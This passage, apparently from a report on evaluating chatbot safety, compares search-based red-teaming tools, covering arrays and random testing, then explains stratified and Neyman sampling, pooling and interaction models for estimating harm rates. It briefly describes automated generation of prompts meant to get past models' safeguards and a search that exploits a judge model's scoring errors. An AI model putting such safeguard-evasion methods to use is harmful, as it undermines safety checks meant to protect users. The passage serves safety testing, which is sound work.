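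The comparison is not entirely fair to ASTRAL, which used its original features while the other methods used a larger set that included typing errors and finer distinctions of style. The search, random testing and four-way coverage can be compared more fairly, since all three used the same features.

Sorokin and colleagues also checked whether the search found different failures or the same one many times. They clustered similar failing prompts from all the methods and measured the share of clusters each method reached.

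| Model | Search | ASTRAL | Four-way coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 58% | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 65% | 88% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 79% | 56% | 89% | 89% |

On the last four models, random testing found fewer failures than the search but more kinds of failure. The researchers describe these models as weaker, with failures that are easier to trigger. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were hardest to find, the search had a small advantage. The search had no explicit goal of finding varied failures, so adding one might improve these results.

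The same tool found more failures than random testing and four-way coverage in two navigation assistants, one of them BMW's. For example, a misspelled English request could make BMW's assistant answer in German. An expert with seven years of experience testing AI systems reviewed nine types of failure and said that earlier testing had missed two of them. The tool accounted for 83% and 60% of the failures found of those two types. The researchers take this as a sign that it is especially good at finding uncommon failures, but the evidence is weak, because its share across all nine types ranged from 48% to 91% and 60% was the third lowest.

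### Why coverage did little better than random testing

One possible explanation is that random testing already covers most combinations of a few features. A random test contains a given *t*-way combination with probability 1/*v*ᵗ, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 random tests contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Conditions that must occur together | Chance of a hit with five levels each | Chance of a hit with three levels each |
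|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 4 | 80% | More than 99.9% |
| 5 | 27% | 98% |
| 6 | 6% | 75% |

The features in STELLAR's safety test had about three levels on average, and each run had about 1,000 tests. If every feature had exactly three levels, a run of 1,000 random tests would include almost every four-way combination of levels, so a four-way covering array would add almost nothing. This is only a rough estimate because some features had more levels than others.

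Small random sets also do fairly well. Kuhn and colleagues' guide compares arrays with random sets of the same size. For ten four-level dimensions, 30 random tests contained 86% of the pairs, and 657 random tests contained 93% of the four-way combinations. In most of the cases examined, random testing needed two to six times as many tests as an array to reach 100%. An array is therefore most useful when the developer can run only a few dozen tests, perhaps because a doctor has to read each response.

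Studies of ordinary software are more favourable to covering arrays. In ten projects described by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, testers using pairwise arrays found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as testers who chose cases by hand, and 13% more defects overall. But the study did not compare pairwise arrays with random testing, and the study's author had founded a company that sells pairwise testing software.

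Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs and found that the share of combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. This is compatible with the results for chatbots. Coverage can distinguish a poor set of tests from a decent one, but increasing it may add little when 1,000 random tests already cover nearly everything.

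The search had a different advantage because it could return to combinations that had already produced unsafe responses. On a weak model, this might also lead it to find fewer kinds of failure. If several of the first 20 tests produce unsafe responses, the search concentrates on similar combinations, while random testing keeps trying the whole space.

Searching works best when safety scores fall gradually on the way to a failure. In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, scores for health advice fell step by step as vulnerability rose, so a search could use the falling scores to move towards the most vulnerable users. But System B's responses are all safe unless three particular levels occur together, so a judge might score every neighbouring scenario as perfectly safe. The search would then be no better than random testing until it happened to hit that combination.

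A search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. It looks for responses with low scores, so it can pick out harmless responses that the judge wrongly scored low as well as dangerous ones. STELLAR's judge, GPT-4o mini, had an F1 score of 0.79 on 1,000 existing question-and-answer pairs, so it made a fair number of errors. Most flagged failures may be false alarms, as in the study by Moshood and colleagues, so a developer should have people check them before fixing or counting them.

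### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

STELLAR found unsafe responses in 27% of its tests of GPT-5-Chat, but its search chose tests that seemed likely to fail, so 27% is not the model's harm rate. Suppose a system always fails in 1% of scenarios and never fails in the others. Random testing would give a failure rate of about 1%. A search that ran a quarter of its tests in the failing scenarios would give a rate of 25%, and one that ran half of its tests there would give 50%.

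Random testing in that study does not measure the failure rate in real use either, because its prompts were all meant to be unsafe requests and it chose features without regard to how often real users combine them. The same is true of a covering array, which may test a very rare combination as often as a common one. ASTRAL's 13%, for example, is an average over 14 categories of harm that the researchers weighted equally.

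A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. As with Kaur's attack campaigns, the result is informative only if the search usually succeeds against unsafe systems and usually fails against safe ones. STELLAR's experiments show that it finds more failures than other methods in the same time, but they don't measure how often it would make an unsafe system look safe.

Finding failures is enough to refute some claims, though. If a developer says that every scenario has a harm rate of at most 0.1%, a tester needs to find only one scenario with a higher rate. The tester can search for a suspicious scenario and then run, say, 100 fresh prompts in it, chosen independently of the search because the search selected the original prompts for having failed. If three responses are unsafe, the claim is almost certainly wrong for that scenario, because a harm rate of 0.1% would produce three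 or more unsafe responses less than once in 6,000 such experiments.

The same procedure can't confirm the developer's claim. If all 100 fresh responses are safe, the tester has learned a little about one scenario and nothing about those the search never reached. Predicting results for the unreached scenarios requires a statistical model of how the scenarios are related.

### Measuring coverage inside the model

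Covering arrays and STELLAR both depend on a handwritten list of features. If the list leaves out something important, such as whether the user has mentioned a child, complete coverage of the listed features will not reveal the gap. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring coverage in the model's internal activity instead.

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Earlier methods for small neural networks counted how many neurons a set of tests activated. Wei and colleagues argue that this works badly for language models because almost any new text activates different neurons, so a tester could raise the count by adding harmless prompts about gardening.

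Their method first records the hidden states for a small set of harmful prompts. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. The researchers treat these directions as representing concepts related to safety. For a new prompt *x*, the activation of concept *j* is

*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼᵀ(*h*(*x*) − *μ*₀),

where *h*(*x*) is the prompt's hidden state, *μ*₀ is the average hidden state of the original harmful prompts and *v*ⱼ is the direction for concept *j*. The formula measures how far the prompt lies from the average in that direction.

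RACC scores a set of tests by how well it covers these concepts, both individually and in combination. The combined scores loosely resemble a covering array, but they use directions inside the model instead of dimensions from the specification. The researchers wanted a score that would rise when a tester added prompts that could get past a model's safeguards, but not when the tester added paraphrases or harmless prompts. They report that RACC behaved this way on several models, unlike the neuron-based measures. They also used it to decide which tests to run first and which attack prompts to sample.

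This could help remove repetition from a large benchmark. If 500 prompts differ in wording but produce nearly the same activations, a developer might run 50 of them and spend the rest of the budget elsewhere. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so outside testers who can only send prompts to the model could not use it. The directions also depend on the prompts chosen at the start, and a direction in which harmful prompts vary may not match any distinction in the safety specification.

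RACC also measures coverage from the prompt, so it doesn't account for the consequences of the answer. If James and the $185,000 earner ask the same question in the same words, the model's hidden states and the measured coverage are identical, even though the specification treats the two cases as different scenarios.

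## Stratified sampling of the scenarios

Covering arrays and searches can find failures, but they don't measure how often users will run into them. To measure that, a developer can draw tests in a way that reflects real use and estimate the average harm rate. The developer then claims only that this average, weighted by real use, is below some limit. That is much weaker than claiming every scenario is safe, and even System B could meet the limit, but supporting the weaker claim takes no more tests for 390,625 scenarios than for 27.

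In *stratified sampling*, the developer first divides the scenarios into groups called *strata* and decides how many tests each stratum gets. This can make the average more precise for the same number of tests, and it guarantees some tests for groups that a random sample might barely include.

### The estimate and its error

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the scenarios into strata, such as low, medium and high vulnerability.
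2. Find the share of real use *w*(*h*) that falls in each stratum *h*, for example from usage data.
3. Run *n*(*h*) tests in each stratum, drawing prompts at random so that each is as likely to come up as in real use.
4. Calculate *p̂*(*h*), the share of responses in each stratum that the judge scores as unsafe.
5. Add up *w*(*h*) × *p̂*(*h*) over all strata.

This estimate is right on average however the developer divides the tests, provided that every stratum gets at least one. The division does affect how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth. The usual measure is the *variance*, the average squared error over many repetitions of the procedure. It is the sum over all strata of

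*w*(*h*)² × *p*(*h*) × (1 − *p*(*h*)) / *n*(*h*).

The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error. The factor *p*(*h*) × (1 − *p*(*h*)) is the variance of a single test. It is zero if the responses in the stratum are all safe or all unsafe, and largest if half are unsafe.

Benchmarks rarely meet the condition in step 3. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that benchmark builders choose the questions but usually write one wording for each, without knowing how real users would phrase it. If people with debts tend to write long, worried messages and the benchmark contains only short, neutral ones, the method gives a precise estimate of the wrong average.

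### Three ways to divide the tests

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests on a system with these harm rates:

| User's vulnerability | Share of use | Harm rate | Unsafe responses per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Medium | 9% | 1% | 900 |
| High | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |

The average harm rate is 0.28%. If the developer drew 10,000 conversations at random, its estimate of this rate would have a standard error of 0.053 percentage points.

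With strata, the developer could give each group the same number of tests (equal allocation) or follow its share of use (proportional allocation). A third option is *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. It makes the number of tests proportional to

*w*(*h*) × *σ*(*h*),

where *σ*(*h*) is the standard deviation of a single test, the square root of *p*(*h*) × (1 − *p*(*h*)). In the example, the products are 0.0284, 0.0090 and 0.0030, so the three groups get about 70%, 22% and 7% of the tests.

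*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) explains why this works. One more test in a stratum lowers the variance by *w*(*h*)² × *σ*(*h*)² / (*n*(*h*) × (*n*(*h*) + 1)). If a test would lower the variance more in one stratum than in another, the developer should move tests to the first stratum until the reductions are equal. For large samples, they are equal when *n*(*h*) is proportional to *w*(*h*) × *σ*(*h*).

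| Allocation | Tests (low / medium / high) | Standard error of the average | Variance compared with a simple random sample | Standard error for the high-vulnerability group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3,333 / 3,333 / 3,333 | 0.052 points | 3% lower | 0.5 points |
| Proportional | 9,000 / 900 / 100 | 0.052 points | 4% lower | 3.0 points |
| Neyman | 7,040 / 2,220 / 740 | 0.040 points | 42% lower | 1.1 points |

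Proportional allocation helps little because a random sample would contain roughly 9,000, 900 and 100 tests from the three groups anyway. Neyman allocation moves about 2,000 tests away from low-vulnerability users, whose results are nearly always the same. A simple random sample would need about 17,100 tests to be as precise as Neyman allocation.

A developer who uses Neyman allocation should not report the raw share of unsafe responses. That share would be about 1% (103 of the 10,000 responses), almost four times the true average. Weighting each group's unsafe rate by its share of use corrects this.

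Equal and proportional allocation are about equally precise in this example, but equal allocation can be much worse in other cases. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) used 8,000 exam questions with known answers to simulate checking only some of a model's responses, which were grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checked responses from GPT-5.5, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with an ideal Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations.

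GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time, so 200 responses drawn without strata would give an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation was therefore worse than not stratifying. It put too many checks on confidence levels that the model rarely reported.

The comparison also changes if the developer sees no unsafe responses. All the estimated variances are then zero, so the developer has to use the rule of three instead. With proportional allocation, 10,000 safe responses rule out an average harm rate above 0.03%. With equal allocation, they only rule out a rate above 0.08%, because all the harm could be among low-vulnerability users, who make up 90% of use but got a third of the tests. Choi and colleagues similarly show that proportional allocation gives the best guarantee among those that don't depend on the unknown rates.

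### Dividing the tests without knowing the harm rates

Neyman allocation requires the harm rates, which the developer is trying to measure. The developer can first run a small pilot in every stratum, estimate the standard deviations from it and use them to divide the remaining tests among the strata.

Using a pilot to estimate the standard deviations can go badly wrong when failures are rare. In the example, a pilot with ten tests per stratum has a 58% chance of finding at least one unsafe response to a highly vulnerable user and none to anyone else. The estimated standard deviations for the other two groups are then zero, so the formula assigns all 9,970 remaining tests to highly vulnerable users, who account for 1% of use. The developer gets a very good estimate for that group but has only ten responses, all safe, from each of the others. The estimated average failure rate would be about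 0.1%, although the true rate is 0.28%.

A simple fix is to keep the estimated variance above zero. Choi and colleagues add half a failure and half a success to each pilot's results, so *x* failures in *m* tests give an estimated rate of (*x* + 0.5) / (*m* + 1). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a lower limit on the variance and a minimum number of tests for each stratum.

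With only ten pilot tests, however, the added half-failure dominates the estimate. A stratum with no failures gets an estimated harm rate of 4.5%, which is 45 times the true rate for low-vulnerability users. If the only unsafe response in the pilot went to a highly vulnerable user, the final division would be about 8,925, 902 and 173 tests, which would lower the variance by 17% instead of 42%.

A pilot of 500 tests per stratum works much better here. It still has a 61% chance of showing no failures among low-vulnerability users, but the estimated rate would then be 0.5 / 501, which is almost exactly the true 0.1%, partly by luck. The larger pilot also wastes no tests, since even the smallest group should end up with about 740.

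Simply combining the pilot results with the later tests makes a system look slightly safer than it is. A stratum that happens to show few failures in the pilot gets few further tests, so its estimate stays low, while one that happens to show many gets more tests, which lower its estimate. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by using the pilot results only for the items in the pilot and estimating the rest of the stratum from the second sample.

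A small pilot can mislead even when it contains some failures. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments with a treatment group and a control group. With bell-shaped outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman allocation did worse than an even split unless one group's standard deviation was at least 1.43 times the other's. With 50 people, the threshold was 1.23. Neyman allocation was also more likely to do worse when outcomes were occasionally extreme, as they are when failures are rare.

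In the worked example, the largest standard deviation is more than nine times the smallest, so Neyman allocation is worth the extra effort. If two strata had harm rates of 1% and 1.5%, the ratio of their standard deviations would be only 1.2, and the developer would probably do better to divide the tests in proportion to use.

Another way to avoid false zeros is to estimate each stratum's variance partly from the others. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, did this for repeated runs of benchmark tasks, treating each task as a stratum. If a model passed every pilot run of one task but failed some runs of others, their method still gave that task a positive variance. They tried it on 107 model-benchmark pairs, mostly in mathematics, science and coding, with 8 to 64 runs per task.

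The method lowered the variance by 12.8% on average with 8 runs per task and by 33.6% with 64, compared with running every task equally often. An ordinary pilot lowered it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even when the researchers chose its settings with hindsight. Knowing the true rates would have lowered it by about 60%. Pilots also cause delays, because the second round cannot start until the first has finished. Shen and colleagues reduced the delay by starting some runs early, but with 8 runs per task there was still no clear overall benefit.

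### Choosing one test at a time

TS-Neyman, a method by Morikawa and colleagues, updates the allocation as results come in instead of fixing it after a single pilot. It starts with a few tests in each stratum and keeps a probability distribution over each stratum's variance. Before each new test, it draws one variance per stratum at random from these distributions, calculates how much another test would help if those values were true, and tests the stratum with the largest gain. The variance of a stratum with few tests is very uncertain, so the method sometimes draws a high value for it and tests it again.

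The researchers compared this with other rules on a simulated pool of 100,000 items and on real online comments, which they grouped by how confident a classifier was about each one. The simulated pool had five strata, with error rates from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the squared error under ideal Neyman allocation, for budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels.

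| Rule | Simulated pool | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Pilot, then a fixed division | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Always test where the estimated gain is largest | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

Values below 1 come from random variation in the simulations. Equal allocation was never more than 49% worse than the ideal, while the pilot could be 38 times worse. On the online comments, the pilot's disadvantage grew each time the budget increased, presumably because the extra labels kept going to the wrong strata.

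The lowest error rate in these experiments was about 2%, 20 times the rate for low-vulnerability users in the worked example. With rarer failures, TS-Neyman would depend for much longer on its initial assumptions about the variances. It also requires the result of each test before the next is chosen, so a developer who runs 1,000 tests at once would have to adapt it. Morikawa and colleagues list very small pilots and testing in batches among the conditions that could affect the method.

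### Using a cheaper model as a guide

A developer may not need a pilot if a smaller model can predict where results will vary. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small "surrogate" model answer every question ten times. They sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed in meaning, and used the share of answers that agreed to estimate each stratum's standard deviation. They then checked the larger model's answers to a sample of questions from each stratum.

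If the surrogate is a poor guide, the estimate becomes less precise but stays right on average, because the sampling within each stratum is still random. On four benchmarks of exam and image questions, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer checked answers than simple random sampling for the same precision. In one comparison, stratifying lowered the squared error by 8.6% with proportional allocation, 16.3% with the surrogate's allocation and 17.2% with ideal Neyman allocation.

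These settings would suit rare failures less well. Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation so that no stratum would get too few tests. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.5, so this constant keeps the allocation close to proportional. In the worked example, highly vulnerable users would get about 133 tests instead of 740, even if the surrogate predicted every standard deviation perfectly. If a small model answers an exam question inconsistently, the question is probably difficult for it, but inconsistent financial advice is not necessarily unsafe. A developer would therefore have to check that the surrogate's answers predict where the larger model does harm.

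The same reasoning can help a developer decide which responses people should review after a model judge has scored them all. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many fewer reviews a developer would need by concentrating them on strata where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. With two strata, the reduction was up to 12.9% when the judge explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one and 10% in the other, but barely 2% when it explained 60% and 30%. The judge tested by Uppaal and colleagues was much further from human ratings on ambiguous requests than on benign ones, so ambiguous requests would be a sensible place for extra reviews.

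### Choosing the strata

Strata that are too broad hide the worst scenarios. In the worked example, merging the medium and high vulnerability groups would produce one group with a harm rate of 1.9%, and the results would not show that some of its members face a rate of 10%. Even the high vulnerability group could be too broad. If a tenth of its users asked about debt, the system might harm all of them and nobody else in the group.

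Dividing the strata further brings back the original problem, because each stratum gets fewer tests. If all the responses are safe, 3,333 tests in each of three strata can rule out harm rates above about 0.09% in any one of them. Crossing vulnerability with three settings and three purposes gives 27 strata with 370 tests each, which can rule out only rates above about 0.8%. With 390,625 strata, most would get no tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) likewise says that covering every intersection of subgroups is infeasible. When many groups share a limited sample, researchers often use statistical models that combine information across groups, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes.

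*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) shows why each group needs enough items. Its audit of a system for moderating harmful content found that the system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language it couldn't identify, compared with 4 of 46 safe items in English. The gap is 8 percentage points, but a sample this small had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The test set could not be enlarged, so the audit could neither confirm the gap nor rule it out.

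More strata do not always make the average more precise. Liu and colleagues compared two, three, five and eight strata on one benchmark and found that five worked best. Compared with simple random sampling, the squared error was 11.5% lower with two strata, 16.3% lower with five and 14.5% lower with eight. Two strata mixed easy and hard questions, and eight left too few checked answers in each stratum.

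The best strata for estimating an average may be useless for reporting. Grouping prompts by a model's confidence can make the average more precise, but it doesn't show whether the system is safe for people like James. Kempermann and colleagues recommend stratifying by vulnerability. A developer who does this can still report the same tests by deployment setting or purpose, although looking at one dimension at a time would miss a failure like System B's.

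The developer should choose the reporting groups before seeing the results, because with 27 groups, at least one is likely to look unusual by chance. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns AI models that stand in for human respondents, recommends basing groups on the decision that the results will inform. It also recommends reporting the worst group's result alongside the average.

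### Precision for the average or protection for small groups

Neyman allocation gives highly vulnerable users more tests than their share of use only because the system's results vary more for them. If the harm rate were 0.1% for everyone, Neyman allocation would match proportional allocation and give this group 100 tests. All 100 responses would probably be safe. The developer could then show that the average harm rate was low, but could rule out only rates above 3% for the users whom a harmful response could hurt most.

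Morikawa and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend a minimum number of tests for each stratum. The loss of precision can be small. Suppose the developer in the worked example reserves 2,995 tests for highly vulnerable users, enough to support a limit of 0.1% if all the responses are safe, and divides the rest by Neyman allocation. The standard error of the average rises from 0.040 to 0.045 percentage points, but the variance is still 27% lower than with a simple random sample. If the group's harm rate really is 10%, the developer will find out within the first few dozen tests that the system exceeds the limit and won't need to run all 2,995.

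The best way to divide the sample among groups depends on the decision the developer has to make. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) studies how to choose participants for an experiment to limit the worst-case loss from a wrong decision. If one decision will apply to everyone and is based on a simple comparison of averages, proportional sampling is best. If each group can get its own decision and the effect is equally hard to detect in every group, equal sampling is best.

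An accurate average is mainly useful to a developer or regulator who wants to know the total number of unsafe responses, or whether a new model produces fewer than the old one. Setting a minimum number of scenarios for each high-stakes group helps the people in that group and anyone deciding whether the system is suitable for them. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients, for example, would learn little from an average in which 90% of the users have low vulnerability.

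A chatbot developer often has to make one release decision for everyone, partly because the system can't tell who is vulnerable. Proportional allocation can be inadequate even for a single decision, because that decision can depend on a small group. If the specification forbids a release when the harm rate for highly vulnerable users is above 1%, the developer needs at least 299 tests with them. Proportional allocation provides 100, so the system could not meet that standard even if every response were safe.

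## Estimating untested scenarios from tested ones

If a specification has hundreds of thousands of scenarios, most will go untested however the developer divides its tests. The developer can still estimate the harm rates of untested scenarios by assuming that similar scenarios have related rates. For example, if a chatbot is careful when highly vulnerable users ask about savings and mortgages, it will probably be careful when they ask about pensions. To make these estimates, the developer uses a statistical model that specifies how the scenarios are related.

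### Adding up the effects of each dimension

Suppose tests have given three of the four harm rates in this table:

| User's vulnerability | Other topics | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| High | 0.5% | Not tested |

Asking about debt multiplies the rate for low-vulnerability users by four, and high vulnerability multiplies the rate for other topics by five. If the two effects are independent, the untested rate for high-vulnerability users asking about debt should be about 20 times the lowest rate, or 2%.

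Multiplying probabilities can give an answer above 100%, so statisticians multiply the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), instead. For small rates, the two are nearly the same. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model for the whole table becomes

log(*p*(*s*) / (1 − *p*(*s*))) = *a* + Σ *b*(*i*) + Σ *c*(*i*, *j*).

Here *a* is a baseline, *b*(*i*) is the effect of the scenario's level on dimension *i*, and *c*(*i*, *j*) is the extra effect of combining its levels on dimensions *i* and *j*. The model is called *pairwise* if it includes the last sum and *additive* if it doesn't. A pairwise model can capture that debt questions are unusually risky for highly vulnerable users, but only if some tests combine debt questions with highly vulnerable users.

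For eight dimensions with five levels each, the pairwise model has 481 parameters, or numbers to estimate. One is the baseline. Each dimension has four effects, one for each level other than the reference level, for a total of 8 × 4 = 32. The eight dimensions form 28 pairs with 4 × 4 = 16 effects each, for a total of 448.

| Effects in the model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Single dimensions | 33 |
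| Also pairs | 481 |
| Also three-way interactions | 4,065 |
| Also four-way interactions | 21,985 |
| All interactions, up to eight-way | 390,625 |

The last model has one parameter per scenario. It includes no assumptions about how scenarios are related, so it can't be used to predict results for untested ones. Adding a ninth dimension would increase the pairwise model's parameters only from 481 to 613, but would increase the number of scenarios to almost two million.

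The model's predictions also depend on the scale. Adding percentage points instead of multiplying odds would give a predicted rate of 0.8% (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) for the untested scenario, not 2%. If the true rate were 0.8%, vulnerability and debt would interact on the odds scale but not on the percentage scale. A developer needs data to determine which scale requires fewer interactions.

Even 481 parameters are a lot to estimate when failures are rare. In 100,000 tests of a system with a harm rate of 0.1%, the developer would see about 100 unsafe responses. Each pair of levels would appear in about 4,000 tests and produce about four unsafe responses. By chance, around 13 of the 700 pairs would produce none, and a model fitted without further assumptions would estimate their harm rate as zero.

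### Partial pooling

If all five tests of a scenario produce safe responses, the raw estimate of its harm rate is 0%, but five safe responses rule out only rates above 45%. Using the average of all scenarios instead would ignore the scenario's own results. *Partial pooling* combines the two, giving more weight to the scenario's own results the more tests it has.

The average of the other scenarios serves as a *prior*, a starting estimate that counts as a certain number of tests. A prior centred on 1% with the weight of 100 tests counts as one unsafe response in 100 imaginary tests. Adding the five real ones gives

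(0 + 1) / (5 + 100) = 0.95%.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a way to score language models on benchmarks, uses the same kind of calculation for pass-or-fail questions. The table shows how the estimate changes with other results.

| Real tests | Unsafe responses | Raw estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 1.00% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1.90% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.17% |
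| 500 | 50 | 10% | 8.50% |

With a prior, the developer can state a probability that the harm rate is below some limit, which a null result alone does not provide. After five safe responses, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.8%, but the prior alone already put that limit at 3.0%. Almost all of the reassurance therefore comes from other scenarios, and a reader who saw only the 2.8% would not know that.

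The weight of the prior should depend on how much scenarios differ. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* uses a standard formula from survey statistics, where researchers have long had to estimate figures for small areas with few respondents:

estimate = *γ* × raw result + (1 − *γ*) × model's prediction, with *γ* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *d*).

Here *σ*² measures how far true rates tend to lie from the model's predictions, and *d* is the variance of the raw result due to limited testing. If scenarios vary widely or the scenario has many tests, *γ* is close to 1 and the estimate is mostly the raw result. In the example with five tests, *γ* is 5/105, or about 5%.

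The developer can also use the formula to combine pooling with an additive or pairwise model, by pulling each raw result towards the model's prediction for that scenario instead of a general average. A few safe answers to highly vulnerable users with debts would then give an estimate near 2%, even if the average over all scenarios were 0.3%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a framework of this kind, at the UK AI Security Institute. It uses log-odds and a hierarchy that groups benchmarks into domains such as coding and reasoning, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Its software fits these hierarchical models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing tool.

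In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the questions is about 78%, mainly because most were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance to be midway between the two domains. Neither estimate reflects how often people use the system for each kind of task.

Another example used 11,650 runs of four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed, so a statistical model with a separate success rate for each task fitted the data better than one without. Giving each prompt in a safety test its own harm rate would account for the correlation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

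These examples measure capabilities, not harm. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each, but they did not compare its estimates with known true rates. They also leave predicting the results of untested evaluations to future work.

### How accurate pooled estimates are

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, did make that comparison. They trained a simple model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then treated its results on 73,988 other admissions as the truth. From these they drew 20 samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate the model's performance for each of 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients in a sample, including one of six Hispanic women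 aged 80 or over.

Their regression included an effect for each race, age band and gender, a separate effect for each of the 32 groups, and some medical information. A penalty on the size of the effects controlled how much the estimates were pooled across groups. With no penalty, the regression returns each group's raw result, and with a very large one it gives every group the same estimate. The researchers chose a penalty in between by testing predictions on data left out of the fit.

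The pooled estimates were much more accurate than the raw ones, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Their 95% confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than those for the raw results, and still contained the true value about as often as they should. However, two older methods that pull every group towards a common average were about as accurate as the regression. In this dataset, most of the gain came from pooling and little from modelling how race, age and gender combine.

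*Prediction-Powered Smoothing* estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of question from a sample of 932 questions, about 27 per type. Pulling the estimate for each type towards a common average barely reduced the error. The typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9 when the method also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and grouped question types by benchmark.

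The difference probably depends on how similar the groups were. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between patient groups on three of their six measures, so the overall average was a good estimate for each group. Question types in mathematics, science and instruction-following probably differ much more. Pooling towards an average is therefore most accurate when scenarios have similar harm rates, which is also when a developer has the least need to examine them separately.

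When scenarios differ, the developer needs information that predicts how. An earlier model's harm rate in the same scenario might help, as earlier models' scores did for phi-4. It could also provide an estimate for scenarios in which the new model hasn't been tested, an extension the phi-4 study suggests. It would be least useful for failures the earlier model didn't have.

### Predicting combined changes from simpler ones

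Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, tested predictions for combinations that their statistical model had never seen. Their tool estimates how well a classifier copes when several things are wrong with its input at once, such as a traffic sign that is dark, blurred and distorted. With three kinds of change and six levels of each, including "none", there are 6³ = 216 combinations:

- 1 has no changes.
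- 15 have one change.
- 75 have two changes.
- 125 have all three.

The tool runs the first 91 combinations and predicts the results of the other 125 with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees fitted to the 91 measured results. Multiplying the accuracies under each change alone would work only if the changes acted independently, and they often interact. If they were independent, a classifier that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be right 50.4% of the time under all three together.

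To check the predictions, the researchers also ran all 216 combinations on five tasks, four with images and one with pairs of written questions. They report that the predicted accuracy, averaged over groups of combinations, had an error of less than 7%, and that the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. Part of the saving came from stopping each test once its result had settled. In the hardest region, where all three changes were at medium to high levels, the error reached 10.9 percentage points on one task.

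An error of a few percentage points is acceptable when accuracy varies from nearly 100% to far below that, but it is too large to show that a harm rate is below 0.1%. The changes in these experiments also don't affect the correct answer, whereas a change in a user's vulnerability does.

A random forest is also weak in safety testing because the failure rate it predicts for three changes together can never exceed the worst rate measured for one or two, since each prediction is an average of measured results. An additive or pairwise model on the log-odds scale does not have this limit. In the debt example, such a model predicted a 2% failure rate although no tested scenario was above 0.5%.

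### How often effects fail to add up

A pairwise model leaves out every interaction among three or more dimensions. Evidence that software failures usually need only a few conditions gives some support for leaving these out, but it does not come from language models. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) looked for interactions between pairs of identity traits in language models' judgments of people. The study used generated descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion. Models then rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and similar traits.

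For each of 738 pairs, such as "woman" and "Muslim", the study compared the average ratings with the sum of the two separate effects. Averaged over 13 open-weight models, only 3.0% of pairs differed detectably from that sum. A third of these exceptions combined gender identity with sexual orientation. The share of exceptions was 7.5% when the questionnaire items were analysed separately instead of being combined into nine traits.

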